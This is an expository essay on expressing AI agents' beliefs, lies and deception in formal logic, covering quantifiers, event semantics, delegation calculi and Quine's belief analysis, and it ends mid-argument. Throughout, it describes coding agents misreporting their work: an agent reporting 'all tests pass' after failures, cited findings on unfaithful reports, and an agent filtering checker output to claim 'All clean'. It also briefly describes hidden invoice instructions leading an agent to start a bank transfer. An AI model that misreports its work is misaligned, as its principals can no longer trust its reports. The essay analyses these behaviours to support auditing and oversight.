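# Expressing claims about other AI agents' beliefs and deception in formal logic

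## The claim to be expressed and seven tests for any notation

Formal logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. Logicians work in artificial languages with an exact grammar and exact rules for when a sentence is true. Since the early 1960s, philosophers and later computer scientists have used these languages to express claims about what someone knows or believes, and have extended them to cover intention and deception.

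AI systems have given claims of this kind a practical use. An agent here is a system, usually an AI system, that acts and produces outputs. An output is anything the agent produces that others can read or act on, such as a report, a message or a call to a software tool. The agent's principal is the person or system it acts for. When someone alleges that an agent deceived its principal, the exact allegation matters, and putting it into a formal language forces the writer to decide what follows from it and what evidence it needs.

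### The running case

A developer, p, asks a coding agent, a, to change a program and run its tests. The tests fail. The agent then sends p a report, r, containing the sentence σ, "all tests pass". A second AI agent, b, reviews the work, compares r with the test log, and writes that agent a deceived p.

The case is invented but ordinary. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or went beyond the agent's own records. In another case from their study, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that the checker had processed 236 files, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.

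### The logic the claims need

First-order logic is the standard starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets it out in full, but only a little of it matters here.

Names stand for particular things: a, b, p and r are names. Variables such as x and y are placeholders. A predicate stands for a property or a relation, and has a fixed number of places to fill. Passed(t), "t passed", has one place. Tells(a, p, r), "a tells p what is in r", has three, which makes Tells a multi-place predicate. Connectives build longer sentences out of shorter ones: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". Two quantifiers express generality, ∀x for "every x" and ∃x for "there is some x". With these, σ becomes

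∀x (Test(x) → Passed(x))

or "for every x, if x is a test, then x passed".

An interpretation gives these symbols meaning. It consists of a domain, which is the set of things under discussion, and an assignment, which gives each name a thing in the domain, each one-place predicate a set of such things, and each three-place predicate a set of ordered triples of them. Tells(a, p, r) is true in an interpretation exactly when the things named by a, p and r, in that order, form a triple in the set assigned to Tells. A sentence that begins with ∀x is true when the rest of it holds for every thing in the domain that x could stand for, and a sentence that begins with ∃x is true when the rest holds for at least one. A model of a sentence is an interpretation in which the sentence is true.

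A conclusion follows from some premises when no interpretation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. One counterexample is therefore enough to show that a conclusion does not follow. For example, σ does not follow from "t is a test, and t passed". In a domain of two tests, t and u, where only t is in the set for Passed, the premise is true and σ is false.

The definitions also have a consequence that anyone writing audit rules should know. If the domain contains no tests at all, σ is true, because nothing in the domain counts against it. An agent that had deleted every test file could report σ truthfully. To exclude that, the writer has to add ∃x Test(x), "there is at least one test". (In the running case there are tests, and they failed.)

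An interpretation records only which thing a name refers to, so two names for the same thing are interchangeable. If p is also the owner of the code repository, and a sent r to p, then a sent r to the owner of the repository. Logicians call a context extensional when such swaps never change the truth of the whole sentence, and intensional when they can. The usual example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, is the planet Venus, which has two old names, the morning star and the evening star. Everyone knows that the morning star is the morning star, but someone who knows no astronomy may not know that the morning star is the evening star. "It is known that …" is therefore an intensional context. First-order logic is extensional by design, since it developed mainly as a tool for mathematics, where 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 can safely replace each other.

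Believing and intending also create intensional contexts. Philosophers call them propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a content that English usually gives in a that-clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown" as its model sentence. Unlike sending a report, which relates an agent to a person and a document, believing relates an agent to something that can be true or false, and it matters how the agent thinks of it. Any account of deception needs attitudes, so it needs contexts that first-order logic was not designed to handle.

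### What b might be claiming

The word "deceived" covers several claims of rising difficulty, and b's evidence may be good for some of them and not for others.

The easiest claim to establish is that a said σ to p, which b can confirm from the message log. To establish the stronger claim that a said σ and σ is false, b also needs the test log. Even then, b could mistake an unsupported claim for a false one. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond the evidence, and they point out that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false. If a had never run the tests, σ would be unsupported but might still be true.

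The claim that a believed σ to be false is the first to mention an attitude, and no test log records what a believed. A false report is weak evidence of that belief, because coding agents are often wrong about their own work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark that takes coding agents through successive stages of a software project, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed a hidden set of tests. If an agent had reported success in the other 47.3%, its report would have been false even though its own tests had passed.

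One way to narrow the gap is to control the agent's input. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, supplies the relevant facts in the task itself, for example through a tool message that a requested file does not exist. A judging model then checks whether the agent's words or actions misrepresent those facts. This largely rules out ignorance as an explanation, but we must still infer what the agent believed from what was in its input.

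The claim that a lied also attributes an intention to a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition, on which a liar states something it believes is false and intends the hearer to believe it. The statement need not be false. If a had read yesterday's log by mistake and today's tests had all passed, r would be accurate, but a would still have lied. The lie also need not succeed. If p distrusts the report and opens the log, a has still lied.

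It has not deceived p, though, because "deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade". To deceive p, a must intentionally bring p to a false belief that a does not share. So b now needs evidence about p as well as about a. Deception doesn't require a lie. If a had written, truthfully, that the tests for the new module pass, hoping p would take this to mean that all the tests pass, p might have ended up just as wrong.

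Definitions of deception vary, which affects what published figures mean. Some philosophers also count honest mistakes that mislead people as deceiving. Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed behaviour in which an agent produces false or misleading statements or actions to misrepresent the situation. Unlike the traditional definition, theirs doesn't require anyone to believe the result. That is sensible for a benchmark, where there may be no one to deceive, but a deception rate measured this way is closer to a rate of attempts. In the tests that follow, "deceive" implies that someone was actually misled.

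Finally, if b is sincere, b believes that a deceived p. This belief contains nested attitudes, since b believes that a intended p to believe σ. b may misjudge what a intended, and a may separately have misjudged what p would believe. b's verdict is also an agent's output, so b may have written it without believing it.

### Seven test inferences

A notation for these claims should yield the right consequences and no wrong ones. The first two of the seven inferences here should be valid, meaning that every model of the premise is a model of the conclusion. The last five should be invalid, meaning that some model makes the premise true and the conclusion false. A proper test needs both kinds, because writing each claim as a single letter with no internal structure, such as D for "a deceived p", is enough to block the last five. But hardly anything follows from D, so this also blocks the first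 two.

These two should go through:

1. From "a deceived p" to "someone deceived someone". An auditor with b's finding on file asks whether there has been any deception at all this month. The answer has to be yes, and the notation should deliver it without further information about a or p.

2. From "a deceived p about σ" to "p believes σ, and σ is false". If p never believed that the tests passed, or if they did pass, then whatever a did, it did not deceive p about σ. (On the DecepEval definition the part about p's belief would not follow, which is why the choice of sense had to come first.)

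These five should fail:

3. From "a believes σ" to σ. Suppose a ran an old copy of the test suite, saw every test pass, and believed σ, while the current suite was failing. The belief is real and the tests still fail. Knowledge is different in this respect, since nobody can know that the tests pass when they don't.

4. From "a believes that deploy-bot is compromised" to "a believes that svc-114 is compromised", where these are two names for one account. Say a has read a security log that uses the first name and has no idea that the billing records use the second. Lois Lane is in the same position when she believes that Superman is strong and does not believe that Clark Kent is. Not everyone accepts this test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* explains, naive Russellians, who think a proper name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses,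 hold that such a swap preserves truth. But a will lock deploy-bot and leave svc-114 alone, and anyone who wants to predict that needs some way to keep the two apart.

5. From "a believes that some account is compromised" to "there is an account that a believes to be compromised". An alert warns a that an intruder has one of the company's forty passwords, without indicating which. Now a believes that some account is compromised, but there is no account it suspects. The two sentences differ in where the quantifier stands: "a believes: ∃x Compromised(x)" against "∃x (a believes: Compromised(x))". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the ambiguity famous in 1956 with "Ralph believes that someone is a spy", which would interest the FBI on only one of its readings. A belief about a particular thing, however anyone names that thing, is called *de re*; a belief reported only by its content, where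 the wording matters, is *de dicto*.

6. From a belief to every logically equivalent belief. The sentence σ is equivalent to "σ, and either the licence server is running or it is not", because the added part is true whatever happens. Yet a can believe σ without ever having considered the licence server. Equivalent contents can also affect people differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a job applicant with a 40% chance of succeeding, which is the same as a 60% chance of failing; people are readier to believe in a good outcome when they hear the first. A defender of the inference could read "a believes" as "a is committed, by what it believes, to". That reading makes the inference more plausible, but it changes the subject from what a believes to what follows from what a believes.

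7. From "a intends φ" and "a believes that φ will bring about ψ" to "a intends ψ", where φ and ψ (phi and psi) stand for any two outcomes. Suppose a intends to send r tonight and believes that the notification will wake p. It does not follow that a intends to wake p. If p's phone were on silent, a would not go looking for another way to do it.

The last of these bears directly on b's accusation. Suppose a wrote "all tests pass" only because the ticket could not close without a status line, and foresaw that p would read the line and believe it. If every foreseen effect counted as intended, b could establish an intention to deceive from foresight alone. b needs further evidence to determine whether a was aiming at p's belief or would have written the same line even if nobody were going to read it.

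## Writing agents, principals and outputs as relations

b's accusation rests partly on facts that involve no attitudes: a was working for p, a wrote r, and r reached p. First-order logic handles facts like these well. Besides Tells(a, p, r), the running case needs three predicates:

- ActsFor(a, p, t): a acts for p on task t.
- Produces(a, r): a produces the output r.
- Deceives(a, p, r): a deceives p by means of r.

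### What the names stand for

Someone has to decide what "a" and "r" refer to, which is less obvious for software than for people. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that edit their own code, split into copies and return to earlier versions. If an agent allowed to spend 100 units splits into two successors that each inherit its authority, the pair can spend 200. Zhu and Wang therefore count every generation as a separate party, even when two generations have identical code.

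The same choice affects b's accusation. If "a" names a piece of software, then anything one session has read counts as something a has read. If one session saw the failing tests and another wrote r from a summary that left them out, using a single name for both would make an honest mistake look like a lie, so it is safer to let "a" name one session.

The name "r" should refer to one particular report, not to its text. If it referred to the text "all tests pass", every agent that had ever written those words would have produced r. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents' tool calls that similarly gives each successful result a fresh identity, even if its contents match an earlier one. If a reviewer approves a summary and the agent then recomputes an identical summary, the old approval does not cover the new copy.

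### How many places a predicate needs

A predicate needs a place for anything that can vary on its own and change the answer to a question someone will ask.

ActsFor needs a place for the task. If a runs tests for p and manages deployments for a second principal, q, we could not tell from ActsFor(a, p) and ActsFor(a, q) for whom a ran the tests. Without a place for the addressee, Tells(a, r) would be true even if a had written r to a log file that nobody opens. If Deceives had no place for the output, b could accuse a of deceiving p but could not link the accusation to one bad report among ten good ones.

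It is always possible to drop a place later. From Tells we can define "a tells someone what is in r" as ∃y Tells(a, y, r). Going the other way is impossible in general, even for someone who has kept records of every pair. Suppose a and another agent, c, forward two reports, r and u, to p and q:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| a sends p | r | u |
| a sends q | u | r |
| c sends p | u | r |
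| c sends q | r | u |

On both Monday and Tuesday, each agent wrote to each principal and sent each report, and each principal received each report. Three two-place logs of these facts would therefore be identical for the two days, but Tells(a, p, r) is true on Monday and false on Tuesday.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate their users, so an outside service cannot tell that an agent is involved. The relation visible to the service then has no place for the agent. The paper's remedy is an access token that carries two identities, one for the user who delegated the authority and one for the agent using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets a somewhat stronger requirement, that third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission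 for the specific action. Expressing these conditions requires predicates of one, two and three places.

The number of arguments in a relation can grow quickly. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) treats authorization as a single relation among an agent, a request, the context in which the agent acts and the satisfaction of a policy. *Identity, Authorization, and Trust in Agentic LLM Systems* (Vargas, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a delegation with seven fields: the principal, the agent, the scope, the constraints, the validity period, the rule for reducing authority as agents pass it on, and a means of revoking it. A seven-place predicate is legitimate, but every statement that uses it has to fill each place with a specific term or a quantified variable.

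### Treating acts as events

Suppose the log records that a told p what is in r, through the ticket system, at 23:40. It follows that a told p what is in r. But if we add places for the channel and the time, Tells becomes a five-place predicate, which has no logical connection to the three-place Tells. We would need an extra axiom for each combination of details that someone might leave out.

The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a way round this in 1967. As Maienborn (2011) explains in *Event semantics*, Davidson took events to be particular things with a location in space and time. A sentence about an action then contains a hidden "there is an event". Davidson simply added a place for the event to the verb. Later writers, often called neo-Davidsonians, went further and gave each participant a separate role predicate. Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020), in *Introduction to Semantics*,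 analyse "Jones buttered the toast" this way: there is an event that is a buttering, its agent is Jones, and the thing it affects is the toast. In the same style, the log entry becomes

∃e (Telling(e) ∧ By(e, a) ∧ To(e, p) ∧ Of(e, r) ∧ Via(e, tickets) ∧ At(e, 23:40))

The event formulas let us drop a detail by dropping a conjunct, with no extra axioms. They also block an invalid inference. If a sent r to p by email at noon and again through the ticket system at 23:40, then a told p by email, and a told p at 23:40. It does not follow that a told p by email at 23:40, because the two premises may be about different events. Tells(a, p, r) cannot distinguish two messages from one.

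These advantages come at a price beyond longer formulas. The three places in Tells guarantee that every telling has an addressee. Nothing guarantees this for events unless we add an axiom such as

∀e (Telling(e) → ∃y To(e, y))

The first test inference, from "a deceived p" to "someone deceived someone", is valid in either notation when the record names p. If the record contains only an event of deceiving by a, we need a similar axiom for deceiving to conclude that someone was deceived.

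Omissions are harder for the event analysis to handle, as McGinn points out in *The Logical Form of Omission Sentences*. If John omits to butter the toast, there is no buttering event to describe. Similarly, an agent a can deceive its principal p by leaving a failed test out of its report, and then there is no event of telling p about that test. If we write only that no such event exists, the formula is also true of every agent that had nothing to do with the task. To single out a, the formula must also include something like ActsFor(a, p, t) and a rule about what an agent owes its principal on that task.

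I expect three or four fixed places to be enough for a monthly audit in which every entry has the same fields. Events are useful when details are often missing, when someone has to count messages, or when the claim is about causes. Deception is partly causal, so a full account of b's accusation may well need to refer to the act of sending r and its effect on p.

### Translating sentences

A few English words cause most mistakes in translation. The formulas below use the one-place predicates Agent, Principal and Inaccurate, and Flags(b, x) for "b flags x".

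| English | Formula |
|---|---|
| a told p something. | ∃z Tells(a, p, z) |
| Everything a told p was inaccurate. | ∀z (Tells(a, p, z) → Inaccurate(z)) |
| Something a told p was inaccurate. | ∃z (Tells(a, p, z) ∧ Inaccurate(z)) |
| Only a told p what is in r. | ∀x (Tells(x, p, r) → x = a) |
| No agent deceives a principal it acts for. | ∀x ∀y ∀t (ActsFor(x, y, t) → ¬∃z Deceives(x, y, z)) |
| If an agent deceives p, b flags it. | ∀x ((Agent(x) ∧ ∃z Deceives(x, p, z)) → Flags(b, x)) |
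| Every agent deceives some principal. | ∀x (Agent(x) → ∃y (Principal(y) ∧ ∃z Deceives(x, y, z))) |
| Some principal is deceived by every agent. | ∃y (Principal(y) ∧ ∀x (Agent(x) → ∃z Deceives(x, y, z))) |

A formula for "every" normally uses "if", and one for "some" normally uses "and". Beginners often write ∀z (Tells(a, p, z) ∧ Inaccurate(z)) for "everything a told p was inaccurate". Someone usually notices the mistake, because the formula requires everything in the domain, including p and the test suite, to be an inaccurate report that a sent to p.

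The opposite mistake is easier to miss. The formula ∃z (Tells(a, p, z) → Inaccurate(z)) seems to mean "something a told p was inaccurate", but an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. The formula is therefore true if the domain contains anything that a did not tell p, such as p itself. An audit rule in this form would flag every agent, including honest ones.

"Only a told p what is in r" translates as ∀x (Tells(x, p, r) → x = a). This formula rules out anyone else having told p, but it doesn't imply that a did. If the English is meant to imply that, we have to add Tells(a, p, r). Reversing the conditional gives ∀x (x = a → Tells(x, p, r)), which means that a told p what is in r and leaves open whether others did too.

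In "if an agent deceives p, b flags it", "an" means "every", although it looks like "some". A word-for-word translation puts ∃x inside the "if" part, which leaves the x in Flags(b, x) outside the quantifier's scope, so it doesn't refer to the deceiving agent.

This vocabulary supports the first test inference, since we can derive ∃x ∃y ∃z Deceives(x, y, z) from Deceives(a, p, r). It doesn't support the second, because an interpretation may assign any set of triples to Deceives, whatever p believes. To support it, we need an axiom that mentions p's belief. An axiom that anything used to deceive is inaccurate would be wrong, because a could deceive p with a carefully chosen truth. We cannot yet state the other five inferences, which concern belief and intention, because a place in a predicate takes the name of a thing and σ is a sentence.

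### Why the order of quantifiers matters

The last two sentences in the table differ only in which quantifier comes first. An example with three agents, a, b and c, and two principals, p and q, shows how much that matters. If we ignore the outputs and consider only which agents deceive which principals, there are 3 × 2 = 6 possible pairs. Each pair is either in the relation or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible relations.

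"Every agent deceives some principal" is true when each agent deceives p, q or both. Each agent has these three options independently of the others, so the sentence is true in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 relations.

"Some principal is deceived by every agent" is true when all three agents deceive p, or all three deceive q. If all three deceive p, the three pairs involving p are fixed and the three involving q are free, which gives 2³ = 8 relations. Likewise, all three deceive q in 8 relations. The relation in which every agent deceives both principals is counted twice, so the total is 8 + 8 − 1 = 15.

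If every agent deceives the same principal, then every agent deceives at least one principal. The 15 relations that satisfy the stronger sentence are therefore among the 27 that satisfy the weaker one, so the stronger sentence implies the weaker. The converse fails in the remaining 12. In one of these, a and c deceive only p, while b deceives only q.

If every agent deceives someone or other, an investigator would examine the agents. If they all deceive the same principal, the investigator would also examine that principal, who may be giving instructions that reward false reports or may never open the logs.

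### Delegation chains of any length

Suppose a does not run the tests itself but hands the job to a sub-agent, c. Then c acts for a, a acts for p, and in an ordinary sense c acts for p. Write Direct(x, y) for "x acts for y by a single delegation", with the task held fixed. A chain of two steps is easy to express:

∃x (Direct(c, x) ∧ Direct(x, p))

A chain of three steps needs one more quantifier, and we can express "at most three steps" by joining the formulas for one, two and three steps with "or". But no first-order formula built from Direct expresses "through a chain of some finite length".

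The proof uses the compactness theorem: if every finite part of a set of first-order sentences has a model, then the whole set has a model. (The reason is that a proof of a contradiction can use only finitely many premises. If the whole set led to a contradiction, some finite part of it already would.)

Now suppose that there were such a formula, Chain(x, y), true exactly when some finite chain of delegations leads from x to y. Consider this infinite list:

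- Chain(c, p)
- ¬Direct(c, p)
- ¬∃x (Direct(c, x) ∧ Direct(x, p))
- ¬∃x ∃y (Direct(c, x) ∧ Direct(x, y) ∧ Direct(y, p))
- and so on, with one sentence to rule out each length.

Any finite part of the list rules out only finitely many lengths. Let n be the longest. Then an interpretation in which c reaches p by a single chain of n + 1 steps, with no shortcuts, makes every sentence in that part true. So every finite part has a model, and by compactness the whole list has one. In that model Chain(c, p) is true, but there is no chain of any finite length from c to p. This contradicts our assumption about Chain, so no such formula exists.

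Real organisations are finite, and compactness does not hold if we consider only finite domains, but logicians have reached the same result there by other methods. We can still write a formula if we know the maximum number of parties. Among 50 parties, the shortest chain between two of them has at most 49 steps, so the formula only needs to list the lengths from 1 to 49.

Another approach is to make Chain a new predicate and lay down rules for it:

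∀x ∀y (Direct(x, y) → Chain(x, y))

∀x ∀y ∀z ((Direct(x, z) ∧ Chain(z, y)) → Chain(x, y))

These two rules let b confirm c's authority by proving that c acts for p when it does. They never let b prove that c doesn't act for p, because an interpretation in which Chain holds between every pair of objects satisfies both rules.

Authorization software solves the problem by going beyond first-order logic. It takes Chain to be the smallest relation that satisfies the rules, so Chain holds only where the rules imply it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines such a relation for AI agents, covering every agent that a user's delegations reach, directly or through other agents. It also shows how to limit onward delegations to K by defining a separate relation for each depth from 0 to K, which is again a finite list.

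Limits on delegation depth are common in practice. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a token that gains a signed block with each delegation. Each block names the agent delegating authority and the agent receiving it, and the first block sets the maximum depth. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, has no policy layer to support deep delegation chains.

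Direct is still needed alongside Chain. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations that Chain does not distinguish. In the first, p delegates to a, and a delegates to c. In the second, p has also delegated to c directly. In both, c acts for p. But if p revokes a's authority, c loses its authority only in the first situation, where it depended on a.

Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows exponentially. With ten agents below the root, at least 2⁴⁵ states, or about 35 trillion, can have identical chains and still require different decisions later. An auditor who stores only who acts for whom, and not the individual delegations, cannot reconstruct those delegations after a revocation.

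### Who says what, and for whom

An older approach to delegation starts from statements. In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993) wanted to explain how a computer should decide whether to grant a request that has come through several other machines. Their logic has three central expressions.

"A says s" means that A has made the statement s, which may be a claim or a request. "A controls s" means that if A says s, then s holds, which expresses trust in A on that subject. "A speaks for B" means that A is at least as powerful as B, so B says whatever A says. Many people define "speaks for" by that consequence, but Abadi and colleagues treat the consequence as a slightly weaker relation that would still be enough in many of the same situations.

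Let m be the request "merge the branch", and suppose c speaks for a, and a speaks for p. The code server trusts p on merging.

1. c says m.
2. c speaks for a, so a says m.
3. a speaks for p, so p says m.
4. p controls m, so m.

The server should merge the branch. The same steps work for a chain of any particular length, one link at a time, without a formula that defines chains in general.

Delegations can also be statements. When p delegates everything to a, p says "a speaks for p", and the server accepts this if it trusts p on the matter. Awkwardly, if the server lets p delegate to anyone, p has also given a the right to delegate on p's behalf. Suppose a says "c speaks for p". Since a speaks for p, p says it as well, and since p controls such statements, c now speaks for p.

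Howell and Kotz's *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains* extends the calculus to allow restricted delegation. Ibrahim and Li's scheme for AI agents likewise treats an unconditional "speaks for" as one type of delegation, alongside types limited in scope, time or depth.

Delegation causes a different problem for reports. Suppose c says σ, "all tests pass", with the same delegations in place. By the same steps, p says σ, so the developer counts as the source of the report that misled them. If a release server trusts p about σ, it will also conclude that the tests pass. But the tests failed, so either one of the delegations does not extend to reports, or the server should not have trusted p about test results, or both. A server can make a request come true by carrying it out, but it cannot make σ true that way, so authority over merging is no reason to trust a principal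 about tests.

Abadi and colleagues write "B for A" to mean that B is acting on A's behalf, with evidence that A has delegated to B. If p delegates to a and a delegates to c, c makes requests as "c for (a for p)", which names each party separately. A server can accept requests from "a for p" and refuse them from c.

Vargas and colleagues apply the calculus to AI agents for this reason. In their example, Sam asks an email assistant to summarise her messages and draft replies. An invoice in her inbox contains hidden instructions, and three delegations later an agent starts a bank transfer. The audit log lists Sam as the person who started it. They argue that the agent should appear in the chain of delegation as a party in its own right, rather than as an invisible stand-in for the user.

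They call such a party a "principal", the term also used in the 1993 paper. There it covers anything that can make a statement: a person, a machine, a group, a communication channel or a cryptographic key. In that sense a, b, c and p are all principals, but in the running case only p is the principal.

One drawback of the logic is that saying is closed under logical consequence. If a says σ, then a also says everything that follows from σ, so an agent whose report contains a contradiction says everything, including "delete the repository". Practical versions avoid this by treating each request as a unit with no internal structure. The calculus of principals is also undecidable in general, so no program can determine for every formula whether it is valid, though Abadi and colleagues give an efficient procedure for a restricted form of the calculus. Finally, "says" has no place for an addressee,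 so "a says σ" does not specify whether a told σ to p, or to anyone.

A valid chain of authority doesn't make a statement true either. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* with AI agents that could request protected actions such as payments. When the proof of authorization was invalid, two of the models still requested the action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, but a fixed check at the tool stopped every request. When an attacker controlled enough of the authorized signers, however, a false claim could pass the same check because the proof was valid.

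Saying something also doesn't imply believing it. A key "says" whatever is in a message that decrypts with it, though a key has no beliefs. Suppose two agents send p the same signed report, one because it misread the test log and the other because it read the log correctly and lied. Every formula built from "says", "speaks for" and "controls" can have the same truth value for both agents.

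## Why belief does not behave like an ordinary relation

We need a symbol for belief to distinguish an agent that misread the log from one that lied. The simplest option is to treat believing, like telling, as a relation between an agent and a thing. Let ThinksCompromised(a, x) mean that agent a believes account x to be compromised. An interpretation would then assign this predicate a set of pairs, as it does for any two-place predicate.

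Treating ThinksCompromised as an ordinary relation fails test 4, in which a has read that deploy-bot is compromised but doesn't know that svc-114 is the same account. Since both names refer to one account, the pair of a and deploy-bot is the same as the pair of a and svc-114. So if ThinksCompromised(a, deploy-bot) is true, ThinksCompromised(a, svc-114) must be true too, even though a may not believe that svc-114 is compromised.

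The predicate ThinksCompromised also fails test 5, in which a knows that an intruder has one of forty passwords but suspects no account in particular. We can write "a believes that some account is compromised" only as ∃x ThinksCompromised(a, x), which is also how we write "there is an account that a believes to be compromised". Because both sentences have the same formula, the inference from the first to the second is always valid.

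We could add an argument place for the believed sentence, but this does not help if the logic stays extensional. In an extensional context, only a sentence's truth value matters, so an agent that believed one false sentence would believe every false sentence.

### Hunting unicorns and believing in spies

The classic diagnosis is in Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), which starts with hunting. "Ctesias is hunting unicorns" seems to have the form

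∃x (Unicorn(x) ∧ Hunts(Ctesias, x))

"Ctesias is hunting unicorns" can't be formalized as "there is an x such that x is a unicorn and Ctesias is hunting x", because there are no unicorns and Ctesias can hunt them anyway. The same form can fail even for animals that exist. The corresponding formula for "Ernest is hunting lions" is wrong if Ernest is a sportsman who would be happy with any lion. It would be right if he were after one lion in particular, such as an escaped circus animal.

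Quine calls the reading with a particular lion relational and the reading on which any lion would do notional. Similarly, someone who wants a sloop may have a certain boat in mind, or may just want "relief from slooplessness". Romance languages can mark the difference in the verb. In Quine's Spanish example, a speaker looking for "un perro que habla" wants a particular talking dog, while a speaker who uses the subjunctive "hable" would accept any talking dog. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that AI agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident expected a check that the grader did not perform, and acted on that expectation. The sentence "they sought to satisfy a check" therefore does not imply that there was one.

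To bring out the structure, Quine paraphrases hunting as striving to find. The two readings then differ in where the quantifier stands:

Ernest strives that: ∃x (Lion(x) ∧ Finds(Ernest, x))

∃x (Lion(x) ∧ Ernest strives that: Finds(Ernest, x))

Test 5 is modeled on the sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy", which is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that Ralph believes there are spies, written Ralph believes: ∃x Spy(x), as most of us do. It can also mean that there is a particular person Ralph believes to be a spy, written ∃x (Ralph believes: Spy(x)), and few people have a belief like that.

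In the relational formula, a quantifier outside the belief clause governs a variable inside it. Philosophers call this "quantifying in". Quine argued that it makes no sense, so keeping track of the quantifier may not be enough.

### One man, two descriptions

Ralph has several times seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he thinks this man is a spy. He also knows of a respectable grey-haired citizen, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach, and he would sincerely deny that this citizen is a spy. Ralph doesn't realise that both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt.

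If Ortcutt is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, then Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy while sincerely denying the sentence "Ortcutt is a spy". Quine was unwilling to accept this conclusion.

The alternative is to let the answer depend on the description. Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy, and does not believe that the man at the beach is. The two reports are then compatible, but ∃x (Ralph believes: Spy(x)) becomes hard to interpret. It is true only if some person satisfies "Ralph believes that x is a spy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, satisfying a condition is a direct relation between a thing and the condition, and doesn't depend on what anyone calls the thing. But Ortcutt, who is both men, would satisfy this condition under one description and not under the other.

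An agent can easily get into Ralph's position. Suppose agent a reads in a security log that deploy-bot has been logging in at odd hours, and concludes that deploy-bot is compromised. It then reads a year of unremarkable billing records for svc-114 and writes in its notes that svc-114 is clean. The developer, p, asks whether there is an account that a believes to be compromised. The only candidate is the account that has both names, which a has judged compromised under one name and clean under the other.

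We can't ignore whether agent a suspects a particular account or only thinks there has been a break-in somewhere, because p can lock the account in the first case but doesn't know which one to lock in the second.

### Quine's remedy

Quine briefly considers giving "believes" two senses, but McKinsey (1998) points out in *The Grammar of Belief* that Quine immediately moves on to a "more suggestive treatment" with a single sense. In this treatment, belief is a predicate that can have two, three, four or more places. Many readers still take the two-sense view to be Quine's final one.

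One of these places is for what the agent believes, so the notation needs names for contents, which Quine calls "intensions". The simplest is a proposition, which we can name by putting a sentence in square brackets, as in [Compromised(deploy-bot)]. Taking out the account's name leaves an attribute, such as z[Compromised(z)], the attribute of being compromised. Taking out two names leaves a relation, such as yz[Controls(y, z)].

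| English | Formula |
|---|---|
| a believes that deploy-bot is compromised. | Believes(a, [Compromised(deploy-bot)]) |
| a believes of deploy-bot that it is compromised. | Believes(a, z[Compromised(z)], deploy-bot) |
| a believes of deploy-bot and the vault that the first controls the second. | Believes(a, yz[Controls(y, z)], deploy-bot, vault) |

Outside the brackets, Believes is an ordinary extensional predicate, so we can swap names for the same thing and replace a name with a variable bound by a quantifier, but we can do neither inside them. The two-place form therefore reports a belief under a description (*de dicto*), and the longer forms report beliefs about particular things (*de re*).

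This passes test 4 because we cannot replace "deploy-bot" with "svc-114" inside the brackets of the two-place form. We can replace it in the three-place form, and should be able to, because that form specifies which account a's belief is about but not how a thinks of it. To decide whether to lock svc-114, p needs the three-place report, but predicting what a will do when it next sees the name "svc-114" requires the two-place one.

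The two sentences in test 5 now have different forms:

Believes(a, [∃x Compromised(x)])

∃x Believes(a, z[Compromised(z)], x)

Nothing so far leads from the first to the second. Test 3 also comes out right, since no rule leads from Believes(a, [σ]) to σ. And we can finally state an axiom for test 2. If we give Deceives a fourth place for the content, the axiom is

Deceives(a, p, r, [σ]) → (Believes(p, [σ]) ∧ ¬σ)

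We need a separate axiom of this kind for each sentence σ, because σ appears inside the brackets as part of a name for a proposition and outside them as a sentence.

The believer's place is also outside the brackets, so a quantifier can bind it without difficulty, as in "someone believes that some account is compromised". If the belief is about the believer, the believer needs a second place outside the brackets. Quine's example is "someone believes he is Napoleon", which becomes ∃w Believes(w, y[y = Napoleon], w).

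A predicate in first-order logic must have a fixed number of places, and this belief predicate does not. As McKinsey explains, Quine later clarified that he meant a single three-place relation among a believer, an intension and a sequence of objects. The sequence has one member for a belief about one thing, two for a belief about two things, and none for an ordinary belief that something is so.

### Believing both without contradiction

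To get from the two-place form to the three-place form, Quine uses a step called exportation, which moves a name out of the brackets. From a's belief that deploy-bot is compromised, we get

Believes(a, z[Compromised(z)], deploy-bot)

From its belief that svc-114 is not compromised, we get the corresponding formula with svc-114 in the last place. That place is extensional, so we can write "deploy-bot" there instead:

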